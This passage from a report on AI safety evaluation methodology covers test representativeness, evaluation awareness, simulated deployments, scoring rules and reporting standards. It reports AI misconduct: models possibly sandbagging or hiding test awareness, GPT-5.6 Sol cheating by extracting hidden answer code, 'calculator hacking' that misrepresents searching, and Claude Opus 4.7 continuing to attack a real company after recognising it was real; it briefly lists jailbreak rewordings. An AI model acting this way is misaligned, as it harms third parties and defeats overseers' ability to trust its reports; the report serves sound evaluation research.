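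The formula depends on two assumptions. One is that the test covers every kind of use. Suppose 5% of the assistant's conversations are about medical emergencies, which nobody tested, and the rest keep the 80/20 split. The tested uses contribute 0.95 × 2.4% = 2.28 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The emergencies could add 0 to 5 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 7.3%. More tests of routine questions and complaints would not narrow this range.

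The other assumption is that each kind of use has the same failure rate in deployment as in the test. A change of configuration can make this false. If the company adds a memory feature that raises the failure rate on complaints from 8% to 20%, the overall rate with an 80/20 mix rises from 2.4% to 4.8%, although the customers and their questions are the same. Changes of this size occurred in the sycophancy tests with Mem0's notes. Reweighting the old results cannot correct for such a change, because the old rates no longer apply. The company has to test the new configuration.

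Qi and colleagues write the formula more generally, as an average over all the scenarios an agent may meet, and allow evaluators to give extra weight to those with severe consequences. The extra weight can be sensible when a rare failure would be a disaster, but the result then no longer estimates how often the system fails.

Some evidence suggests that published benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. Kaur compared the wording of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This difference is expected, since few people ask a chatbot for harmful instructions. The benchmarks may still resemble the requests of people who do, but Kaur could not check this because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

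### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test with plenty of representative cases can still count the wrong thing as a failure. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on OpenAI's test of hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4, so the new model looked more willing to produce hateful content. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing hateful material, which its policies allow. The test had a construct validity problem because its score partly measured willingness to translate. Matching the prompts to real use would not have solved this, because the score would be just as misleading if users asked for translations as often as the test did.

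Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, describe how such problems build up as researchers start with an abstract idea such as toxicity, choose prompts to represent it, and reduce the model's responses to a number. Each step may lose part of the original idea. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. An insult and instructions for violence can therefore each count as one failure.

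A test can measure the right property and still lack external validity because its conditions differ from those in deployment. In the same review, 68% of benchmarks used only one user message and one reply. Such a benchmark may accurately measure whether a model refuses harmful requests in a single exchange but give little indication of how it responds after twenty messages from a persistent user. Even the answer format can matter, as Gringras found when he removed the multiple-choice options.

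Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. A margin is reasonable when conditions are uncertain, but the measured rate can also be higher than the rate in deployment. For example, OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts produced a failure rate far above the estimate for ordinary traffic.

A model may also learn to refuse particular wordings without avoiding the harm in general. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting the request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. If so, a high score on the original wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other forms. Evaluators can check by rewording their prompts and by testing with types of attack they have withheld from developers.

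### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. This matters because the model might then behave better in a test of propensity than it would in use, or sandbag in a test of capability, which means deliberately doing worse than it can.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI says Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developers to remove the capability being tested or block its deployment. This gave the model a reason to score below 50% on one of the tasks, but it scored 99.6%. It did not sandbag in any of Apollo's other tests of this kind either.

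Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in 52% of samples from that task, found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought its alignment was being tested. In some samples, the model explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception evaluation. Apollo found such signs in 0% of the counterfactual samples, which lacked the incentive to do badly. The incentive probably made the model suspect a test. This is a problem for evaluators, because they cannot test whether a model responds to an incentive without including one.

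The high score has at least two explanations. GPT-5.5 may not sandbag, or it may answer correctly when it suspects a test but would sandbag if it believed the consequences were real. If both kinds of model would score 99.6%, the score is not evidence for one explanation over the other. A larger sample would not help, because it would reduce the effect of chance but not show whether behaviour in the test carries over to real use.

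In the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model answered wrongly less than 1% of the time, even if this group contained all the wrong answers, which made up 0.4% of all samples. That would be reassuring if the model had been unaware of the test in those samples, but the absence of signs does not establish this, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

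Awareness was less common across Apollo's GPT-5.5 tests as a whole, at 22.1% of samples, but this was up from 17.3% and 11.7% for pre-release versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apollo found awareness so strong in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that it cited this as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

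A decline in visible test awareness would not show that a model had become less aware. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo as saying of GPT-5.6 Sol that such a decline could mean either that the model is less aware or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. Forkast concludes that Sol has learned to hide its awareness, because Sol reasons more often than its predecessor did about how its work will be graded. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because thinking about grading is not the same as recognising a safety test, and evaluators were able to see this reasoning.

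METR (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from its own tests of Sol. It says that if future models misbehave much less, it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models may have learned to evade detection. This position is coherent, and it allows for some results to be reassuring. A gradual decline in misbehaviour that developers can explain is good news, but a sudden disappearance in models that reason a great deal about their tests could mean that they are hiding it. Evaluators need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in deployment, to tell real improvement from evasion. The EU's Code of Practice also addresses this problem by requiring developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026).

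### Tests built from real use

A possible remedy is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers measure the same misbehaviour in actual use and compare it with the forecast from the test.

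Simulated deployments are much harder to recognise than traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 was given complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests, 5.12% of those from the simulated deployment and 5.38% of those from real use. The cues that revealed the traditional tests included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name. The experiment measured whether a model could recognise a test when asked, not whether it would notice one while working. But if a model can't tell the difference even when asked, it will find it hard to behave well only in the simulation.

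The forecasts were informative but not consistently accurate. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

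The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

They then tested the two assumptions behind the reweighting formula separately. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on both old and new conversations to measure the effect of a changed mix of conversations. They compared its simulated replies with its real ones on the same kind of traffic to measure the effect of a changed environment. The changed environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected.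 Even a company that tests on its own users' conversations can get badly wrong results if the test configuration differs from the one its users will get.

Matching the deployment environment is hardest for agents, because a simulated agent must not delete real files or send real emails. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the model had a copy of the code, past tool responses and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

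Other limits are harder to remove. The ChatGPT forecasts exclude business customers, programs that use the API and conversations with attached files, so they may not hold for those uses. Old conversations also lack the requests that users will make only once a model has new abilities or tools. Simulations can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

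Outside evaluators face a further problem because they can't access a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteered their conversations may have left out sensitive subjects, and that the ways people use AI have since changed.

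Some people who build safety benchmarks prefer evidence from real use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of such benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. None of the five reported using published benchmarks when they described how they evaluated safety in their own work. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback to assess deployed systems. One said that a benchmark score mainly lets a company claim its product is fine, and another worried that scores give developers a false sense of safety.

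Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that developers would soon train new models on any prompt he published, so he gave each set of prompts an expected expiry date. Another had planned to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it.

Five people recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts cannot show how common these views are. Their reasons are plausible, though, because user logs reflect changes in use that a fixed set of prompts misses. But companies rarely share these internal evaluations, so buyers and regulators see mainly the benchmark scores that these developers don't use themselves. Li and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish at least a general description of their methods.

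## What an evaluation report must state

A buyer or regulator deciding whether a published score applies to a particular system first needs to know what the evaluators wanted to show. Evaluators who want to show that a model can break into a computer network should give it the best set-up an attacker could plausibly build. If they want to show that it does this better than another model, they should give both models the same set-up. The same score can be good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second, so what a report states should depend on what it claims.

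### Three claims and the evidence each needs

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators lists a suitable harness and the evidence to report for each of three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do a type of task when the set-up brings out its best credible performance | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, elicitation advice, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claim |
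| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another in a shared set-up | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget, the cost, and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a given kind of attack | A set-up that produces the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The behaviour at issue, the safeguards under test, the attack strategy and its harness, and the effort allowed |

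Readers make a mistake when they use evidence for one claim to support another. A low score with a shared harness is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because the harness may omit a feature the system needs. A high score with a harness built for one model does not show that the model itself is better than other models.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) illustrates the second mistake. The benchmark tests AI agents on long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, models ran in their developers' own harnesses where possible, so Claude Opus 5.5 used Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra used Codex. Under OpenAI's scheme, the resulting ranking is a comparison of systems and should be labelled as one. It is useful to a company choosing between those products,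 but a company that plans to put the models into its own software needs another test.

The playbook is a proposal by OpenAI, which has an interest in how others test its products. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. A rival's model might do worse in a harness that OpenAI designed. Results also depend on how evaluators interpret "credible", since a developer and a critic may disagree about how hard a credible attacker would try. OpenAI acknowledges that a weak attack can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. Evaluators should therefore state the attacker's assumed skill, tools, time and money, so that readers who disagree with those assumptions can discount the result.

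### Claims about what a system tends to do

OpenAI's table has no row for propensity, and a footnote leaves open how outside evaluators should test it. Such a row would have to separate two claims. The first is that a system will sometimes do something, such as sabotage its operator's work. Evaluators can support this claim by searching for the situation most likely to provoke sabotage, and one confirmed case is enough. The second is that the system does it at a certain rate in ordinary use. To measure that rate, evaluators must test the system with the harness, instructions and mix of tasks it will have in use, because searching for bad cases inflates the measured rate, as it did in PersistBench.

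A failure rate also needs the right denominator, which is the number of tasks where the failure was possible. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without exceeding its permissions, but only 20 of them gave it a tool that would have let it do so. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 15% for tasks where that failure is possible. Using all 1,000 tasks as *n* would wrongly give 0.3%.

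It is just as important for a report to define the behaviour it measures. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cyber-security attempts. The broken rule could be anything from a minor procedural limit to a ban on attacking bystanders, so a reader needs the rules and the number of attempts that broke each one, including failed attempts.

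Finally, the report should quote what the model read about its limits. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. Quoting the text also lets readers distinguish a model that exceeded an unstated limit from one that ignored an explicit prohibition. Apollo's results with GPT-5.5 show why the report should also include any evidence of whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

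### The minimum record

OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim, the test's content, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. It treats prompts and memory as parts of the harness, and its list has no separate entry for permissions or for uses the test doesn't cover. These four have such large effects that a minimum record should list each separately. Its twelve entries would be the claim, model version, prompts, tools, memory, permissions, safeguards, budget, attempts, scoring rule, checks and uses not covered.

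If a report doesn't state its claim, readers tend to take the result as an answer to their own question. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) names two questions: whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR also says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so readers can't cite the summary as proof that Anthropic followed its own rules.

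A report should identify the model version by date or snapshot and state the reasoning effort. Developers can update a model without changing its name, so a reader who has only the name may apply an old result to a different model. Evaluators can also attribute results to the wrong model, as Gringras did when an older Gemini model answered his sycophancy questions.

The prompts include the standing instructions and the test questions. If a report leaves them out, readers may credit the model with caution that came from its instructions. Prompts can also interfere with the harness. Gringras points out that current interfaces provide a single slot for standing instructions, which safety rules and harness instructions have to share. In all ten cases of a small trial with GPT-5.2, a benchmark's restrictive safety prompt stopped a harness called RLM from working as intended.

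If a report doesn't say which tools a system had, readers may assume that accuracy and confidence stay the same when the system gains a search engine. Leaving out memory is at least as risky, given how much Mem0's notes increased sycophancy. The report should state whether memory was on and what it contained, because a memory that is empty on the first day of a test may hold hundreds of notes after six months of use.

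A report needs to list an agent's permissions separately from its tools, because a list of tools does not show what the agent may do with them. An agent listed as having email access might only be able to read messages, or it might also be able to draft or send replies. If the report omits the permissions, a company may apply a result from a supervised agent to an unsupervised one. If a person approved actions during the test, the result also depends on how carefully that person checked them.

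"Safeguards off" is ambiguous because a model can have several layers of safeguards. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the company's public products, but they still had their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions without that training, and results from the two set-ups could differ greatly.

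When a model is tested with safeguards on, readers may mistake a blocked task for one the model can't do. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Tamindir. Excluding cyber-security, biology and alignment moves Astra from third place to first. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to its looser filters. The full ranking is a fair guide for customers who will have the same filters, but not for someone comparing the models' underlying ability in biology.

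A score reported without its time or token budget looks like the best the system can do, even if a larger budget would have raised it. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. GDPx allowed up to eight hours per task, and the last column below shows the expected cost per success, calculated by dividing the average cost of a task by the success rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
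|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

Opus completed slightly more tasks than Carbon, but each of its successes cost nearly three times as much. Cost per success also matters for dangerous capabilities, because a low success rate provides little protection if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

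The number of attempts can change a headline figure even more. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but if a report gives 40% without mentioning the ten tries, someone who will use the model once may think success is eight times as likely as it is.

A report's list of uses it does not cover should include any that readers are likely to assume it covers. For example, METR states that its summary for Opus 5.5 does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, which readers could easily assume it does. Performance can also differ between kinds of work within a single job. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them,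 and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. An average of these rates would overstate the agents' success for a team that only writes code for running models.

A model's performance on tasks that a program can grade is a poor guide to its performance on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company that has seen only a model's coding scores could easily expect better designs from it.

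### The scoring rule

Evaluators often treat scoring as something that happens after the test, but the choice of rule can change a result as much as a new harness can. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same set of runs:

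| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each rule also makes a questionable assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not do the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the runs assumes that nothing important is lost, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model, which is why the interval is so wide.

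METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Its judgement that Sol was not far ahead of other models rested on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Reporting 11.3 hours without the rule or the alternatives would have made the measurement look far more certain than it was.

Smaller choices can also reverse a finding. A program sometimes cannot read the answer in a model's reply, and the evaluator must either count that reply as unsafe or leave it out. On Gringras's multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points when unreadable replies counted as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. He recommends reporting both results. If one shows that a harness helps and the other shows that it hurts, the test has not settled the question.

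### Checking the conditions

Evaluators may describe their test conditions in good faith and still be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cyber-security tests. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

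The models were looking for a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its target and attacked a real company with the same name, where it gained access to several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

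A report that listed "no internet access" for these tests would have recorded what Anthropic intended instead of the actual condition. The error also makes the models' behaviour hard to interpret. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe a simulation hasn't shown that it would knowingly attack one. But the false instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway.

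Anthropic says testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner. A useful entry in the record would therefore give the evidence for a condition, such as "Internet access was blocked. Before the test, staff tried to reach ten outside addresses from each machine and failed. Network logs show no outside traffic."

Checks can miss incidents. Anthropic found the three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search overlooked a set of transcripts from machines that were also online, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents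 as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, though it depends partly on one of Anthropic's own models recognising misconduct by others. A report should therefore state what the search covered, how it worked and what it could have missed.

Besides the test environment, OpenAI wants evaluators to check for five problems in the results: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. Contamination means that the model had seen the answers in training or could look them up during the test. Evaluators can look for it by checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. For each problem, readers need to know how many cases were affected and how the evaluators scored them, as in METR's treatment of cheating. "We checked for reward hacking" is too vague, because it could mean that someone read every transcript or only a handful.

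A report should also state who could change its text. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Publishing a successful jailbreak would help attackers, and publishing test questions lets developers train on them. Evaluators can instead describe the kinds of question, print a few examples and say what they have left out.

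### Choosing among configurations

A complete record describes one configuration, but a system can have many. Suppose an assistant's tools, memory, permissions, reasoning effort and system prompt each have four options. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 configurations, and testing each one on 300 cases would take 307,200 runs.

The most common configuration should come first, because it affects the most people. The worst credible case should come second. This is the combination of settings most likely to cause harm, among those a user could actually have. For an office assistant, it might be a long conversation, a memory full of the user's opinions and permission to send email without approval. A good result in this case gives some reassurance about milder configurations, but only if the settings have the expected effect. Map-reduce, for example, made Opus more sycophantic but Llama 4 less so.

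The report must next cover pairs of settings that interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Evaluators can test for an interaction by running four configurations. Suppose an assistant fails 2% of the time with neither memory nor search, 4% with memory alone and 3% with search alone. If the effects added up, it would fail 5% of the time with both. If it fails 12% of the time instead, the interaction accounts for the other 7 points. With 1,000 cases per configuration, the margin of error on that 7-point figure is about 3 points, so the interaction is clear. With 100 cases per configuration, the margin is about 9 points, and the apparent interaction could be due to chance.

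Evaluators won't know about every interaction between settings in advance, but a method from software testing lets them look for interactions with fewer cases. Five settings form ten pairs, and two settings with four options each can combine in 16 ways, so there are 160 combinations to cover. Each configuration contains ten of them, one for each pair, so 16 well-chosen configurations, called an orthogonal array, can cover all 160 exactly once. At 300 cases per configuration, this takes 4,800 cases, compared with 307,200 for testing every configuration. The method can miss a problem that appears only when three particular settings coincide, so evaluators still need to test the worst credible case.

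Gringras asks for broader coverage, with tests of the full range of harnesses that developers and their customers intend to use, including at least one that splits up the task. This is realistic for a company with three products, but a developer whose customers build thousands of systems will have to choose which ones to test. He also proposes publishing the results as a grid, with a row for each safety measure and a column for each configuration, and deliberately leaves out an overall score. A grid also makes untested configurations visible as missing columns.

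Evaluators should choose both the configurations and the boundaries of a domain before they see any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, recommends registering the whole plan in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, and explaining any later departures from it.

### When to test again

A new test is necessary after any change to the model, what it reads or what it can do. Such changes include a new model version, further training, a rewritten system prompt, a new tool, a memory feature, wider permissions and the removal of a safeguard. Further training is a particular concern because even a little can create or reverse emergent misalignment. If only the mix of users changes, it may be enough to reweight the old results, and if only the stakes change, to decide again what failure rate is acceptable.

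Repeating the full test after every small edit to a prompt would be expensive, so a company can keep a fixed set of cases and run those after each change. If a system normally fails 2% of the time, 200 cases will produce 4 failures on average. A company that investigates whenever there are 9 or more will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time when the failure rate hasn't changed. It will notice a rise to 10% almost every time, but a rise to 5% only about two times in three. A short test can therefore find severe damage reliably, but passing it is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

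Some systems change without anyone editing them, because their stored memories accumulate and the web pages they search change from month to month. Evaluators should give results for such systems an expiry date.

A report must also state any changes to the test. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models in the new set-up. OpenAI notes this with approval. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken an effect of the new software for progress in AI.

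### Rewriting "the assistant is 98% safe"

Imagine that a company sells an assistant to pharmacy chains, which use it on their websites to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines. The company advertises it as "98% safe" because graders judged 980 of 1,000 replies safe. A complete record of the same test might look like this:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often the assistant gives unsafe advice about over-the-counter medicines in ordinary use |
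| Model version | Snapshot of 1 September 2026, medium reasoning effort |
| Prompts | The website's standard system prompt (full text in an appendix); 1,000 real customer questions in English, of which 800 were routine and 200 mentioned a pregnancy, a child or another medicine |
| Tools | Search of a library of medicine leaflets; no web search |
| Memory | None; every question began a new conversation |
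| Permissions | Answers only; no access to orders or customer records |
| Safeguards | All of the website's filters on; model's safety training intact |
| Budget | Up to 2,000 tokens per reply |
| Attempts | One per question for the main result; three for each of the 200 higher-risk questions, 30 of which drew at least one unsafe reply |
| Scoring rule | A reply is unsafe if it contradicts the leaflet or omits a warning that applies to the customer; two pharmacists graded each reply and a third settled disagreements; 60 refusals counted as safe |
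| Checks | Staff confirmed that the test system and website had the same prompt, filters and leaflets, and found no test questions in the developer's training data |
| Uses not covered | Prescription medicines, other languages, follow-up questions, deliberate attempts to obtain dangerous advice, and any version with memory or ordering |
| Result | Routine questions: 4 of 800 unsafe (0.5%, 95% interval 0.2% to 1.3%); higher-risk questions: 16 of 200 unsafe (8%, 95% interval 5% to 13%) |

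The advertised 98% is arithmetically correct, but it depends on four-fifths of the questions being routine. For a chain where half the questions are higher-risk, the expected rate of unsafe replies is 4.25%, more than twice the advertised 2%. The 98% also includes the refusals, so only 920 of the 1,000 customers would have received a safe answer. A buyer who reads only a summary needs the difference between the two groups and the main limits on the result:

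"In a test of single questions in English about over-the-counter medicines, the assistant gave unsafe advice on 0.5% of routine questions and 8% of questions that mentioned a pregnancy, a child or another medicine. These rates apply to the September 2026 version without memory or ordering and do not cover prescription medicines, follow-up questions or deliberate misuse."

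## Published reporting standards and how far they are followed

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card includes the model's intended uses, so readers can see in which domain the developer expects it to work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as the most widely adopted format for reporting on models. Large developers now publish much longer versions, often called system cards.

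A card describes a model, however, and may report many tests run under different conditions. Readers cannot tell from an intended use such as "general assistance" whether a particular score came from a model with web search, a long memory or its safeguards off. Developers may also alter a familiar benchmark. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but it also made o3's score not comparable with scores on the original version.

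### Nine current proposals

More recent proposals cover the evaluation itself. STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, which could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on who the evaluators are, who pays them, what access the developer gave them and who reviewed their work.

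PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, begins with evaluators registering their goals, design and plan before any testing. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) lists what another team would need to repeat a test of a pipeline. A pipeline is a system that combines several steps, such as document search, tool use and a chain of prompts.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that gathers results that are already public, converts them to a common format and shows readers what is missing, without requiring evaluators to fill in another form. It also traces each score to its origin. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as published by the company Artificial Analysis.

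Governments have also issued voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its own guidance in July 2026, which still linked to the January version. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a second draft, on designing assessments for particular organisations, with comments open until 6 October. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), covers reporting and is one of a series of posts by members of the network.

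| Proposal | Tests covered | What evaluators should report about conditions |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities | Exact model version, safety measures active during the test, elicitation methods, number of runs, results under alternative conditions |
| Audit Cards | Audits of AI models | Whether the test covers the model alone or its scaffold too, type of access, safeguards on or off, computing power, time, and changes that would make the result obsolete |
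| PREP-Eval | Any AI evaluation | The plan, registered in advance, and any departures from it |
| ReproEvalCard | Pipelines built on language models | Prompts, set-up of any model used as a judge, a snapshot of the material searched, records of intermediate steps |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | At minimum, temperature and output limit; for agents, also the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits |
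| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks | Test settings, details and data of the evaluation, and claims with suitable qualifications |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | AI systems of any kind | Depends on the assessment, which each organisation designs around its own objectives |
| International network | Automated tests, mostly of capability | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, the company running the model, safeguards on or off, number of attempts, scoring method |
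| ISED | Any evaluation | Purpose, context of use, method, model version and settings, prompts, uncertainty, conflicts of interest |

The lists differ partly because they serve different readers. Someone who wants to repeat a test needs to know the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A hospital deciding whether the result applies to its own system benefits more from knowing which tools and permissions the test used. Unlike the minimum record in the previous section, neither STREAM's summary checklist nor the minimum fields in Evaluation Cards list memory or permissions separately.

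This omission does little harm in STREAM's own field, since a model that answers written questions about biology has no files to delete. But McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to areas such as cyber-security would be relatively straightforward. For a hacking agent, the most important condition may be whether it had internet access, so the extended checklist would need an entry for that.

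The network wants evaluators to name the company that ran the model, because companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or in a compressed form. A hospital that buys a model from a cheaper supplier could get worse results than the evaluator did, even with the same model name and prompts. The network also warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best result on those questions will probably overstate how well the system does on new ones. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test.

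Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to say in advance what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a new context of use. A buyer who knows little about AI could then check whether an old result still holds. STREAM similarly guards against claiming more than the evidence supports by recommending that evaluators state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out.

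### Agents, propensities and the interpretation of results

The network's guidance excludes tests of agents, propensities and safeguards, as well as the interpretation of results. An unreported test condition is most likely to mislead in these areas. An agent's result, for example, depends heavily on its permissions and instructions, and even an accurate capability score may need interpretation before a hospital can use it.

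The scope is narrow for practical reasons. The network wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, including new ones, and expects automated tests to be among the first they run. It says that many of the same practices apply to agents, and refers readers to other work on agents, including the NIST draft and a protocol by METR. It suggests no other guidance for propensity tests, but advises evaluators to report any signs that a model recognised the test, which is at least as important for propensities as for capabilities.

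ISED's post asks evaluators to describe the context of use well enough for readers to judge how far a result generalises. For example, a test might represent a typical user, a specialist or a criminal, and it might allow one attempt or hundreds of rewordings of the same request. For complex systems, ISED says only that describing the configuration can take quite a lot of detail, and refers readers to a companion post from Singapore.

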